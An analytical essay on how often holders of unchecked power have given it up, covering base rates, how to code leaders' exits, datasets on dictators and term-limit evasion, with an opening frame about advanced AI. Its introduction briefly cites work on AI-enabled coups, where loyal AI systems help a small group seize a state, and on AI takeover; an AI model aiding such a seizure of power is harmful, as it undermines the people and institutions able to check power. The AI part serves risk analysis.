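# How often holders of unchecked power have given it up: base rates, selection bias and the case of advanced AI

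## What counts as giving up power, and what a base rate is

Unchecked power is power that no court, army, party, electorate or rival can reliably stop its holder from using or keeping. It comes in degrees, and even the harshest dictators have held it only in part, because they needed soldiers to obey them and officials to do their jobs. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more urgent to know whether someone whom nobody could stop would still stay within limits. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state, describes how a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader could end a dictator's dependence on other people. Nobody has yet held power of that sort, so the historical evidence comes from rulers who had less, and from how often those who could have kept power chose to give it up.

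### Base rates, denominators and reference classes

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group in which some outcome occurred, before anyone considers what is particular about a new case. Suppose a republic has had 40 presidents. Ten lasted a few weeks and never controlled the army firmly enough to choose whether to stay. Of the other 30, who had a real chance to stay, 24 did so until they died or were overthrown, and six handed power to a successor and retired. The base rate of giving up power is 6 in 30, or 20 per cent.

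The denominator is the 30 presidents who had a real chance to give up power, whether or not they did. Adding the ten weak presidents gives 6 in 40, or 15 per cent, but wrongly counts ten people who had little power as having clung to it. Counting only the presidents who retired gives 6 in 6, an error that social scientists call selection on the outcome.

The reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the odds in a new one, and there is usually more than one to choose from. Suppose that 12 of the 30 presidents had seized power by force, and that one of those 12 later retired. For a colonel who took power last week, the closest reference class is those 12, which gives a rate of 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. For an elected president, it is the other 18, of whom 5 retired, or about 28 per cent. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* reasons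 similarly that a person who decided to take over is not a random person and is likely to be less moral than average. If that is right, a rate taken from all heads of government would overstate the chance that a usurper gives up power.

Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. In the comments under *sense making about extreme power concentration*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, two people argued about whether countries that grow rich on natural resources become more autocratic. One gave Congo or Nigeria as the common case and called the base rates "pretty bad". The other replied that the argument concerned only countries that were already rich democracies when the resource money arrived, and that the record for those was one out of one, while conceding that the sample was a single country. Both could be right about their own class. But one out of one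 is almost useless as a rate, since an outcome with a 50% chance would produce the same record half the time.

### Three tests

So much for the denominator. The numerator needs a rule as well, because in real cases nobody supplies the information that a president "went home". Relinquishment means giving up effective power, and not only the title, when the holder could probably have kept it. A case has to pass three tests:

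1. The holder could probably have stayed.
2. The holder gave up effective power and not only the title.
3. Nobody forced the exit.

No archive can settle outright whether a ruler could have stayed in power, because that is a judgement about something that did not happen. The useful evidence is whether the army was still taking orders, whether the ruling party had another candidate ready, and whether the ruler was well enough to go on. Health is easy to overlook, but a dying president who resigns gives up something he was about to lose anyway. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the manual for a dataset of political leaders since 1789, therefore uses separate codes for voluntary retirement and for departure because of ill health.

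A leader can be forced out even when no one breaks a rule. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009), which presents a dataset of leaders since 1875, calls an exit irregular when someone removes the leader in breach of explicit rules and established conventions. Most such removals involve force or the threat of it, as in coups, revolts and assassinations. Pressure can also produce a legal resignation, which is harder to recognise as forced. *Going, going, gone?* (Gleditsch, Olar and Radean) argues that protest threatens a leader directly, because citizens who refuse to comply are hard to govern, and indirectly, because members of the ruling coalition become more likely to defect. A president who resigns in the second week of a general strike, after two of his generals have stopped answering his calls, may have followed the constitution but had little power left to give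 up.

The opposite mistake is to attribute a scheduled exit to pressure. Licht (2022), in *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015*, points out that a leader's exit does not prove that foreign pressure worked if the constitution had already fixed the departure and the successor had long been the heir apparent. A ruler may also leave because of a revolt they were strong enough to survive. Such a ruler was able to stay but was still forced to leave, so ability to stay and absence of force need separate tests.

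### Rafael Trujillo, 1938 to 1942

The test is effective power because a ruler can leave office without giving up control, as Rafael Trujillo did. Trujillo commanded the Dominican army when he won the presidency in 1930. According to Country Studies, a series of national histories from the US Library of Congress, he was the only candidate the army allowed to take part, and he announced his own victory with 95 per cent of the vote. By 1934 he had no organised opposition and stood for re-election alone. He controlled the officer corps through fear and patronage, and changed officers' postings often so that none built up a following. In January 1938 he announced that he was retiring to "private life" and would not run again.

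On paper, this is a nearly ideal case of giving up power. An incumbent with no rival and an obedient army stepped down at the end of his term, citing the American custom of two terms, which did not bind him.

Time, the American news magazine, predicted that year that Trujillo would be no less a dictator in private life, since he had nominated a loyal henchman, Jacinto Peynado, to succeed him. Peynado, who had a neon sign on the front of his house that read "God and Trujillo", became president on 16 August 1938. According to Time's *Squeeze Play*, Trujillo now ruled "as generalissimo of the army". He took the presidency back in 1942, passed it to his brother Héctor in 1952, and was still in charge when assassins killed him on 30 May 1961. According to Country Studies, he exercised absolute power even when he was not president and left the ceremonies to puppet presidents.

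A researcher who tracks only the title of president will record that Trujillo left office twice at the end of a term, which looks like restraint, even though he held effective power for 31 years until he was assassinated. Goemans and colleagues define the leader as the person who exercised de facto power, and they illustrate why with Trujillo's absence from the presidency, which they date from 16 August 1938 to 18 May 1942. They also mention Plutarco Elías Calles, who dominated the Mexican government for six years after his presidential term ended in 1928, through the party he founded.

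Trujillo's departure from the Dominican presidency in 1938 doesn't count as giving up power, because no power changed hands. Whether he was forced out is arguable. In October 1937 his army massacred as many as 20,000 people, most of them unarmed, in an attack on Haitians living in the Dominican Republic. He had already begun campaigning for re-election and dropped out after the uproar abroad, so foreign disapproval may well have been the reason. Yet Country Studies records no direct effort by the United States or any other country to remove him from power. The US Secretary of State did demand negotiations and an indemnity, and Trujillo agreed to pay $750,000, later reduced by agreement to $525,000.

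Power can also change hands while the ruler keeps the title. In most European monarchies today, the king or queen keeps the throne but a prime minister governs, so counting vacated thrones would miss whatever power those royal houses gave up.

When different people have the most influence over different areas of policy, Chatterton and colleagues treat whoever decides foreign policy as the de facto leader. When influence differs between regions, they look for the person with the most influence over about half the population or more, or, if there is no such person, over the capital. Their data are easy to misread in cases like Trujillo's, because a leader who moves by regular means from one type of office to another gets a new row, and the old row is recorded as ending in a regular exit. Unique codes for individual leaders are still in preparation, so a user who counts rows could mistake a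 change of office for a loss of power.

Suppose that two of the six retired presidents in the invented republic kept ruling through a brother or a protégé, and that a third left only when tanks surrounded the palace. Then only three gave up power, and the base rate drops from 20 per cent to 10, although the list of presidents and the dates haven't changed.

### A scale of exits

The tests have yes-or-no answers, but real departures differ by degree, so it helps to order them by how much choice the ruler had.

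| Exit | What happens | Is it relinquishment? | Label in Goemans and colleagues | Label in Chatterton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in office | The ruler keeps power to the end | No | Natural death | Natural death |
| Overthrow | A coup, revolt, assassin or invading army removes the ruler | No | Irregular, or removal by another state | Irregular, or deposition by a foreign state |
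| Departure under pressure | The ruler resigns while protesters, officers or party colleagues push | Seldom, and only if the push did not decide the matter | None of its own | None of its own |
| Obedience to a rule | The ruler goes at a term limit or after losing an election | Only if the ruler could have broken the rule | Regular | Regular, in a subgroup for term limits and defeats |
| Unforced surrender | A ruler who could stay retires or abdicates | Yes, if effective power goes too | Regular | Regular, in a subgroup for voluntary exits |

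Rulers who die in office also belong in the denominator of the base rate. A president who dies after 30 secure years, for example, could have stepped down during any of them.

Neither group of researchers has a separate category for leaders who leave under pressure. A president who does so counts as a regular exit if he followed the formal procedures and as an irregular one if he was removed by force. "Regular" is therefore a poor proxy for "voluntary". Goemans and colleagues count voluntary retirement, term limits and electoral defeat all as regular exits, which suits their purpose of separating lawful changes of leader from violent ones, but not a count of how often leaders gave up power. For example, a prime minister who loses an election in a country where losers always leave has not given up any power he could have kept.

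The finer codes help somewhat. The subgroups in the *Codebook* separate leaders who chose to retire from those who reached a term limit, but a coder still has to decide what was voluntary, often from thin evidence. Licht subdivides lawful exits between 1960 and 2015 by the manner of exit and by the tie between the outgoing and incoming leaders. This lets a user distinguish heirs from challengers, which helps in judging whether power really moved. Handing over to an heir doesn't settle whether the old ruler kept power, since some protégés turn on their patrons, but a ruler who hands over to a challenger has clearly lost more than the title.

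Studies of how rulers leave draw the line at different points on this scale. If one study counts every lawful exit as giving up power and another counts only exits where no rule or threat pushed the ruler to leave, the first will report a much higher rate from the same history. A reader can compare percentages from two studies only after checking where each draws the line.

### Restraint without leaving

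Leaving office is one kind of restraint. It has a date and historians seldom miss it, which partly explains why scholars have counted it. A ruler can also accept limits while in office, for instance by obeying a court he could close. And a holder of power can decline to use an advantage, as when a general who could take the capital during a crisis leaves his troops where they are. He gives up no post and submits to no new rule. When nobody could stop a person, these two kinds of restraint matter at least as much as leaving office, because that person might stay for life and still govern within limits, or might hold no public office to resign from.

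Declining an advantage is the hardest of the three for an outsider to identify. In February 1930, when rebels marched on the Dominican capital, Trujillo kept the army in its barracks and declared himself neutral. He had already made a deal with the rebels' leader, and he was president by August, but an observer during the march could have taken him for a soldier who refused to meddle in politics.

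Most data on giving up power cover only departures from office. Chatterton and colleagues list 46 variables for each leader, and the closest to a limit on power is whether the legislature had to approve the leader's appointment. Goemans and colleagues record how leaders entered and left office, what happened to them in the following year, and personal details such as age and gender. These records don't show whether a president spent 12 years in office obeying the courts or jailing judges.

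## How rulers have left office since 1875

Most leaders of independent countries have left office lawfully. The Archigos dataset, compiled by Goemans and colleagues, covers 3,025 spells in power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. A spell is one unbroken period in office, so a politician who lost power and later won it back appears twice. Almost two thirds of the spells ended in a lawful, or "regular", exit.

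| How the spell ended | Spells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,955 | 64.6% |
| Irregular exit | 577 | 19.1% |
| Natural death in office | 184 | 6.1% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.4% |
| Retirement because of ill health | 60 | 2.0% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |
| Unknown | 3 | 0.1% |
| Leader still in office when the data end | 169 | 5.6% |

### Why 65 per cent is not a rate of restraint

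The 65 per cent figure combines retirements with term limits and lost elections, and most leaders in the dataset were probably never close to unchecked. Four in five had come to office by the rules of their country. Half of the spells in office lasted two years or less, one in twenty less than three weeks, and only one in twenty more than 16 years. Wim Kok, for example, resigned as Dutch prime minister because of a parliamentary debate about Dutch responsibility for the Srebrenica massacre, but he had no unchecked power to give up, since a Dutch prime minister can't govern against parliament.

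The data include so many leaders like Kok that the overall share of regular exits could be the same whether unchecked rulers usually gave up power or never did. Suppose that 300 of the 3,025 leaders were unchecked and all of them held on until death or overthrow. The other 2,725 could still account for all 1,955 regular exits, and the share would still be 65 per cent. It would also be 65 per cent if all 300 had retired peacefully and 1,655 of the others had left by regular means.

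The 65 per cent figure is almost certainly too high for a ruler who seized power, even as a forecast of lawful exit. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who entered office irregularly were more than three times as likely as others to lose power irregularly.

Licht's finer codes for lawful exits from 1960 to 2015 help to break down the 65 per cent, since they separate exits that suggest political failure, such as a lost election, from exits that don't. According to the data's web page, *Regular Turnover Details*, the codes come with supporting information on political pressure and on nonpolitical leaders, such as interim and technocratic executives. Caretakers matter for the denominator because someone who runs a country for four months until an election was never in a position to stay in power.

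To count relinquishments, a researcher could therefore start with the lawful exits, exclude caretakers, defeats and exits under pressure, and then closely examine the leaders who handed over to an heir. But the codes don't show what would have happened if a leader had refused to go. A Norwegian prime minister's retirement and a president for life's can look alike in the data, so the researcher would also need separate evidence of how much power each of them had. On their project page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875 - 2004*, Goemans and colleagues promise finer exit codes and information on term limits in future versions. The version available there, 4.1, extends the data to the end of 2015.

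### What happened to leaders in the following year

Goemans and colleagues also looked at each leader's first year out of office and recorded the harshest punishment he or she suffered.

| Manner of exit | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

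A leader who expects a coup may have more to fear than losing office. Four out of five leaders who lost power irregularly were exiled, imprisoned or killed within a year. Domestic opponents or foreign states removed 501 leaders after 1918. The armed forces of the leader's own country removed more than half of them (260), while popular protest removed 31. In Haiti, 64 per cent of former leaders suffered some punishment. Eight Haitian presidents lost office one after another between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, one was imprisoned, one died in a bombing, one was executed, and a mob dragged the last from the French legation and tore him to pieces.

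Goemans and colleagues use these figures to criticise the common assumption in political science that losing office is the worst thing that can happen to a leader. If a leader may be imprisoned or killed after losing office, it can be rational for him to start or prolong a war with little hope of success, because even a small chance of staying in power is worth a great deal to him. Similarly, a ruler may stay in office long after he has stopped enjoying it because only the presidential guard protects him from his enemies. His refusal to leave is then weaker evidence that he loves power than it seems.

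The 93 per cent is a poor guide to how safe a dictator would be if he retired, since it mostly describes leaders like Kok, whose countries seldom punish anyone for having governed. The leaders who preceded 56 transitions to democracy between 1974 and 2004 are a closer comparison. Sixteen of them, or 29 per cent, went to prison or into exile. But that group mixes rulers who arranged their departure with rulers like Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who had to flee. A retiring dictator also has to worry about more than one year, because whoever promises him safety may lose power too, and by then the dictator has no army to enforce the promise.

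Fear may also push some rulers to leave early, while they can still bargain. The data on punishment cannot show which effect is larger, but they suggest that a low rate of giving up power among past dictators reflects the danger of leaving as well as the dictators' characters.

### Dictators in their obituaries

Estimating how often powerful rulers left by choice requires a sample that excludes democratic leaders such as the Dutch prime ministers. In *Only In It for Power and Wealth*, a doctoral dissertation at Aarhus University, Thorsen (2020) studied 297 dead dictators who had ruled at some point between 1945 and 2008. She read up to four newspaper obituaries for each, including one from the New York Times in about 90 per cent of cases. She mainly wanted to know whether dictators care about anything beyond their own power and wealth, and she used how willingly they had left office as one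 piece of evidence.

Thorsen scored departures on a three-point scale, from completely forced to completely voluntary. Seven per cent of the dictators stepped down voluntarily and another 22 per cent "somewhat voluntarily", for a total of 29 per cent. The middle group includes dictators who accepted an election defeat when they might have been able to stay by force. It also includes Manuel Odría, the general who ruled Peru from 1948 to 1956. He called elections, did not run, and apparently did not try to rig them, but his regime was so unpopular and under so much public pressure that she did not count his exit as fully voluntary.

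The 7 per cent figure fits the definition of relinquishment used here better, though some of the 22 per cent may also qualify. A dictator who accepted an election result relinquished power if he could have annulled it, but not if he knew the army would no longer shoot for him. An obituary of a few hundred words often leaves it unclear which was the case.

With so few cases, chance also affects these shares. The usual 95 per cent margin for a share p among n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.9 percentage points for 7 per cent of 297. Wilson's interval, which works better for small shares, is 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Thorsen's correlations with the step-down scale are based on at least 250 dictators, so n is between 250 and 297. At 250, the interval widens slightly to 4.4 to 10.9 per cent. The interval for the combined 29 per cent is about 24 to 35 per cent.

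These intervals assume that each dictator's exit was independent of the others, which often wasn't true. Brazil's generals, for example, passed the presidency to one another within a single regime. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show, even if the coding is correct.

Fewer than a third of Thorsen's dictators died in power or left because of poor health, so excluding them would raise the 7 per cent only to about 10. They should be counted anyway, because they too could have retired.

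Obituaries may be biased sources, because people tend to speak kindly of the dead and Thorsen used only Western newspapers. She compared 15 of her cases with longer studies based on biographies and histories. The two largely agreed, and the obituaries did not systematically make dictators look more idealistic. A trained assistant independently coded 50 dictators and broadly agreed with her, but tended to judge some of them slightly more self-interested. For a handful of dictators, Thorsen also compared Russian and Brazilian obituaries, which were on average a little kinder than the Western ones.

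Thorsen's findings about motives make the low rate of voluntary departure more striking. She judged 25 per cent of the dictators, about 74 people, to be very ideologically motivated, a category that requires strong evidence and includes Julius Nyerere of Tanzania as well as Pol Pot of Cambodia. Seven per cent of the whole sample, at most 21 people, left voluntarily. Even if all of them had come from the most idealistic group, no more than 28 per cent of that group would have left voluntarily. The correlation between motivation and willingness to step down is positive but weak, at 0.24. Thorsen expected this, because an idealist also wants to stay unless he believes that the country would be better off without him. Believing in a cause may even give a ruler a reason to distrust every possible successor.

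### Lee Kuan Yew after 1990

Thorsen's examples of voluntary departure include Nyerere, the Argentine general Pedro Aramburu, and Phaedon Gizikis of Greece, whose regime was already falling apart in 1974. The best known is probably Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Thorsen places Lee among the most ideologically motivated dictators and among those who clearly did not enrich themselves.

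Lee could almost certainly have stayed on as prime minister. He was 67, his party dominated parliament, and nobody forced him out. After stepping down, he remained in the cabinet for 21 years, first as Senior Minister under his successor, Goh Chok Tong, and then as Minister Mentor, a new title he held from 2004 to 2011 under his son, Lee Hsien Loong. He also kept the leadership of the ruling party until 1992.

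Lee's handover is best labelled a partial relinquishment, since neither a plain yes nor a plain no could be justified with much confidence. He gave up the right to decide, and Goh, who led the government for 14 years, was not a henchman like Peynado, whom Trujillo installed. But Lee stayed in the cabinet, where few ministers would have found it easy to overrule the founder of the state, so he kept much of his ability to persuade and perhaps to veto.

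Thorsen's label fits her scale, which measures how freely dictators left office, not how much power they gave up. Moving Lee out of the voluntary group would only lower her rate from 21 in 297 to 20 in 297. But if a third of the group had kept as much influence as Lee did, moving all of them out would lower the rate from 7 per cent to below 5.

### A table of 126 rulers

A second count of dictators, the *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) by the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, lists 126 authoritarian rulers of countries with at least 10 million people, mostly since the Second World War. It includes rulers who had come to power without free and fair elections or who had "ruled with total control". Unlike Thorsen's statistics, it gives a name, dates and a cause for every exit, so readers can dispute individual entries.

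Nineteen of the 126 entries are labelled "voluntary retirement". Another 55 rulers lost power by force or pressure and survived, 24 died naturally in office, 12 died by violence, and 15 were still in power. The remaining entry, for Sani Abacha of Nigeria, has two labels because he died of a heart attack amid rumours of poison. Voluntary retirements make up 15.1 per cent of all 126 entries, or 17.1 per cent of the 111 for rulers who had left office.

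Four of the nineteen are especially doubtful:

- Jorge Videla left the Argentine presidency in 1981 and another general of the same regime, Roberto Viola, took over. The junta kept control of the country.
- Reynaldo Bignone, the last president of that regime, organised elections after continued demonstrations in which a protester died. The table itself answers "Yes/No" to whether he was pushed out.
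- Hu Jintao handed the Chinese leadership to Xi Jinping after ten years, as the party then expected. Whether he could have stayed is unclear.
- Deng Xiaoping appears as retired from 1987, but he remained the most powerful man in China after that date.

Without these four, 15 of the 111 left voluntarily, or 13.5 per cent. The table's notes cast doubt on three more. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia lost an election, the constitution barred Daniel arap Moi of Kenya from running again, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan "still retains significant influence and power". A strict reader might also exclude Fidel Castro, who gave way in old age to his brother, and Surayud Chulanont, who led only an interim government in Thailand. That leaves ten, or 9 per cent. They include some fairly clear cases, such as Olusegun Obasanjo, the first military ruler of Nigeria to transfer power peacefully to civilians,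 but also Odría, whose exit Thorsen scored as only somewhat voluntary.

Other reclassifications would raise the rate. The table lists Aramburu as killed in office, but he gave up power in 1958 and guerrillas murdered him in 1970. Thorsen counts him as having left voluntarily. And if Kaunda's electoral defeat counts as a voluntary retirement, it is hard to see why the defeats of Augusto Pinochet in Chile, Hastings Banda in Malawi and Alejandro Lanusse in Argentina count as forced. The researchers explain that they distinguished the cases mainly by whether they thought the ruler genuinely wanted to transfer power or lacked alternatives. Adding Aramburu, Pinochet, Banda and Lanusse to the original nineteen gives 23 of 111, or 21 per cent.

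| Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues: regular exits among all spells that had ended | 68% | 67–70% |
| Thorsen: voluntary and somewhat voluntary | 29% | 24–35% |
| American Foreign Policy Council: generous recoding | 21% | 14–29% |
| American Foreign Policy Council: labels as published | 17% | 11–25% |
| American Foreign Policy Council: without the four most doubtful | 14% | 8–21% |
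| American Foreign Policy Council: strict recoding | 9% | 5–16% |
| Thorsen: voluntary only | 7% | 4–11% |

Reasonable people could therefore code the same 111 exits differently and report anything from 9 to 21 per cent, far below 68 per cent.

The list of rulers is also incomplete. It omits Lee because Singapore is too small. It also omits Nyerere, although Tanzania is large enough, and Jiang Zemin, who led China between Deng and Hu. King Abdullah is the only Saudi ruler included. Adding Nyerere would raise the rate slightly and adding kings who died on the throne would lower it, so the net effect of the gaps is hard to guess.

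The table helps to explain why Thorsen's figure is lower. She relied on obituaries, so she could include only dictators who had died. Ten of the Council's 19 voluntary retirees were still alive when the researchers compiled the table, compared with 15 of the 55 rulers who survived being forced out. Restricting the table to the dead leaves nine voluntary retirements among 86 rulers, or 10.5 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent in the full table. Thorsen's 7 per cent is probably too low for the same reason, though not necessarily by as much.

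The table also shows that leaving power can be dangerous. Aramburu was killed twelve years after he stepped down. Videla and Bignone are both listed as having died "forcefully", which covers death in prison as well as execution and murder. A general who looked at Argentina and decided to stay in power would have had reason to fear leaving.

### Rulers who had not left, and rulers who never got the chance

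Fifteen rulers in the Council's table were still in office in 2019. Statisticians call such cases censored because observation stopped before the outcome was known. Dividing 19 by 126 assumes that none of the fifteen will ever retire, while dividing by 111 leaves them out, even though some had already stayed in power for decades. If all fifteen eventually retired, the rate would be 34 in 126, or 27 per cent, but that looks unlikely. Idriss Déby of Chad died in 2021 of wounds from a battle with rebels, and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in 2024. Hun Sen handed the Cambodian premiership to his son in 2023 but kept the leadership of the ruling party, so his case, like Lee's, is hard to classify.

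Another difficulty is that some rulers die before they might have retired. Thomas Sankara ruled Burkina Faso for four years before soldiers killed him in 1987, at the age of 37. Nobody knows whether he would have retired at 60. Murder, overthrow and natural death are competing risks, meaning that whichever comes first rules out the others. A country with frequent coups will have few voluntary retirements even if all its rulers would eventually be willing to retire, because few last long enough.

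Counting years as well as rulers avoids this problem. Suppose in each year a ruler has a chance v of leaving voluntarily, a chance f of being overthrown or killed, and a chance d of dying naturally. If these chances are small and constant, the share of rulers who eventually leave voluntarily is v/(v + f + d).

The rulers in the Council's table served a total of about 1,830 years, including the fifteen sitting rulers' years up to then. With the published labels, v is 19/1,830, or 1.0 per cent a year. The rate is 3.7 per cent a year for overthrow and violent death together, and 1.3 per cent for natural death. The formula then gives the familiar 17 per cent.

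If f is zero, as it is for a ruler whom nobody can remove, and the other two chances stay the same, the share who eventually retire rises to 44 per cent. Rulers are no more willing to go, but none is removed before retiring. Doubling f from its original value would cut the share to 11 per cent. A rate per ruler therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the job was, so it does not carry over to a ruler who faces a different level of danger.

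The 44 per cent assumes that the yearly chance of retirement would stay the same without any threat of removal, but some of these men retired because they felt threatened, so it is not a forecast for unchecked rulers. It also doesn't show how long reigns would last, which would be more than 40 years on average with those two chances.

The yearly rate is more useful for a question with a deadline, such as whether a secure ruler will step down within the next ten years. One per cent a year amounts to roughly a 10 per cent chance over a decade, if nothing else removes the ruler first. The strict recoding gives about 5 per cent and the generous one about 12. These figures don't account for age, which has a strong effect. Seven of the 19 voluntary retirees were 75 or older when they left, so a ruler of 45 is probably less likely to retire in the next decade than the average suggests. A ruler who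 retires at 80 is also giving up fewer years of power.

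## Whether leaders obey term limits

A dictator with no fixed term could retire at any time, and nobody records his decisions to stay. A term limit sets the date of that choice in advance. Every leader who reaches it must either leave or find a way to stay, so a researcher can list everyone who faced the choice before checking what each one did.

Term limits are also hard to break quietly, because everyone can see when a president's time is up, whereas people can argue about whether a government respects free speech. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) give the example of China, whose government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution without amending it. When Xi Jinping wanted to be able to serve more than ten years as president, his party changed the constitution, and 2,958 of 2,964 legislators voted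 in favour.

### How many tried to stay

Versteeg and colleagues surveyed nearly every country that had a presidential term limit in its constitution at any point after 2000. They found 234 cases, across 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term had run out by August 2018. A president who won an extension and then reached the new limit is counted twice, as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia is for 2006 and 2010. The researchers used news reports and earlier studies to determine whether each president had tried to stay in office. They counted an attempt only if it involved a formal step, such as an amendment bill or a court case, or concrete steps by the president that led to major protests or a campaign of intimidation.

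Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to get round term limits, of which 40 succeeded. When a president's last permitted term was ending, the president or their allies tried to get round the limit 26 per cent of the time and succeeded 17 per cent of the time. (They write that "one-third" tried, which doesn't match their counts.) Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president, so 23 per cent of incumbents tried to keep power for themselves.

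According to the abstract of *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, the share who tried rises to about half outside the world's strongest democracies. If nearly all 60 attempts came from those weaker democracies and autocracies, they had about 120 of the expiring terms, and about one in three of the presidents in those cases stayed on. Strong democracies would account for the other 114 or so expiring terms and almost none of the attempts. They dilute the overall rate, as Dutch prime ministers dilute the figures on regular exits. The abstract's figure of half may be somewhat too high, since its figure of one-third for all countries is too high.

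Baturo's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits* covers all types of regime and finds that, of about 200 presidents elected under a term limit between 1960 and 2010, more than a quarter extended their stay in office. This figure counts only successes, so it should be compared with the 17 per cent for the later period, not the 26 per cent. The later rate may be lower simply because more of those presidents governed democracies. Open defiance of the constitution explains little of the difference, because it was rare earlier too. Versteeg and colleagues found no case since 2000, and an earlier count they cite lists only nine since 1870, three of them after 1960.

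Two studies of term limits in Africa seem to conflict. *The Institutionalisation of Power Revisited* (Tull and Simons, 2017) starts from a "seemingly growing number of attempts" by presidents to overcome their term limits. *Law-abiders, lame ducks, and over-stayers* (Cassani, 2021) covers 49 sub-Saharan countries from 1990 to 2019 and finds that leaders increasingly respect them. Both can be right, because term limits became common only in the 1990s and more presidents have reached one since. Suppose four of eight presidents evaded their limit in one decade and six of twenty in the next. The number of evasions would have risen by half while the rate fell from 50 to 30 per cent.

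### Ways of staying

Versteeg and colleagues sorted the 60 attempts by their main method.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Presidents often try to amend the constitution because that makes a longer stay legal. Sixteen of the 40 proposed amendments would have abolished the limit, and Versteeg and colleagues report that all sixteen passed. Fifteen would only have added a term, and eleven of those failed, probably because weaker presidents proposed them. The count for abolition leaves out a failed attempt. Bakili Muluzi of Malawi tried to abolish his limit in 2002 and fell three votes short, then asked for a single extra term and failed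 again. The researchers presumably counted him only among the presidents who sought an extra term.

Some presidents abolish the limit in stages. A peace agreement after the civil war in Tajikistan restricted Emomali Rahmon to one seven-year term. A referendum in 2003 allowed him two more, and another in 2016 removed the limit. Uganda dropped its term limit in 2005, and in 2017 its legislature dropped a rule against presidents older than 75, which would have kept Yoweri Museveni from running again. In Rwanda, 98.9 per cent of voters approved an amendment that could keep Paul Kagame in office until 2034, while restricting later presidents to ten years.

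A new constitution can also let an incumbent stay past a term limit without mentioning him. Omar al-Bashir seized power in Sudan in 1989. The constitutions of 1998 and 2005 both limited presidents to two five-year terms, and each restarted his count. Delaying elections works best when a country is in real turmoil. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola should have left in 2002, the year a long civil war ended, but the country didn't hold its next presidential election until 2012.

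Ruling through a successor, as Trujillo did in 1938, is the least reliable method. Versteeg and colleagues count six attempts, of which two succeeded. In the better-known case, Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008, left the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev for four years and then took it back. In the other, Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan handed over to his son but died within two months, so he had little time to rule through him. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's own party turned against him because he chose his wife as successor. Six may be an undercount, since the study included a successor only if he or she was widely seen in the country as easy to control.

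### Self-coups

A president can also break the limits on his power without changing the date he must leave office. In 1992 Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Political scientists call this a self-coup, from the Spanish *autogolpe*.

Zhu (2024), in *Autocoups Redefined*, distinguishes taking more power from staying in office longer, and uses "autocoup" only for the latter. Zhu argues that it would be irrational for a president to expand the powers of his office only to pass them to someone else. Fujimori fits this well. A new constitution in 1993 let him run again, he won in 1995, and his supporters in Congress then passed a law of "authentic interpretation" under which his first term did not count toward the limit. He won a third term in 2000 and fled to Japan the same year.

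But the argument assumes that leaders are ambitious, and a study of restraint has to measure that ambition. Zhu's definition of an autocoup excludes a president who closes parliament, rules by decree and leaves on time, but includes one who obeys every court and gains an extra term by lawful amendment. Zhu also counts any election that the incumbent wins with more than 90 per cent of the vote. The dataset, which runs from 1945 to 2023, therefore covers much more than term-limit evasion, and a rate calculated from it would not be comparable with the 26 per cent.

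### What stopped the failed attempts

Twenty of the 60 attempts failed. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* describes popular resistance as the main obstacle and courts as mostly ineffectual. It reports that only the Colombian Constitutional Court ever halted an attempt, and that courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful ones.

Courts blocked two more attempts among the study's own cases. Only one attempt to have a term limit reinterpreted failed, and a regional court defeated it. In Guatemala, the constitution barred close relatives of the president from succeeding him, so Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom to run, but the Supreme Court still barred her. Courts therefore account for three of the 20 failures, or 15 per cent, which still supports the view that they seldom stop a president.

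A court also needs someone to carry out its ruling. In 2009 the Constitutional Court of Niger ruled against a referendum that would have given Mamadou Tandja three more years. He replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the referendum, and soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. In Colombia, by contrast, Uribe stepped down in 2010 after the court blocked his referendum on a third term, although his approval was 90 per cent by some reports. He could still have called an assembly to write a new constitution, because the court had not ruled that out.

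Versteeg and colleagues attribute twelve of the fifteen failed amendments to unexpected resistance. They also describe two that failed because the president's party turned against him (in Zambia and Nigeria), one that the Colombian court stopped, and two attempts that ended in military intervention (in Niger and Honduras). These counts add up to seventeen, so the categories must overlap.

The individual stories overlap as well:

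- In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building after the Senate approved a plan for Horacio Cartes to run again. The Catholic Church and an opposition party had joined the campaign, and Cartes announced his withdrawal in a letter to the archbishop.
- In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament after 27 years of Blaise Compaoré. Prominent allies had already left him to found their own party, and the army then forced him to resign.
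- In Malawi, students, churches and foreign donors campaigned against Muluzi, but eight members of his own party also voted against him in a ballot that he lost by three.

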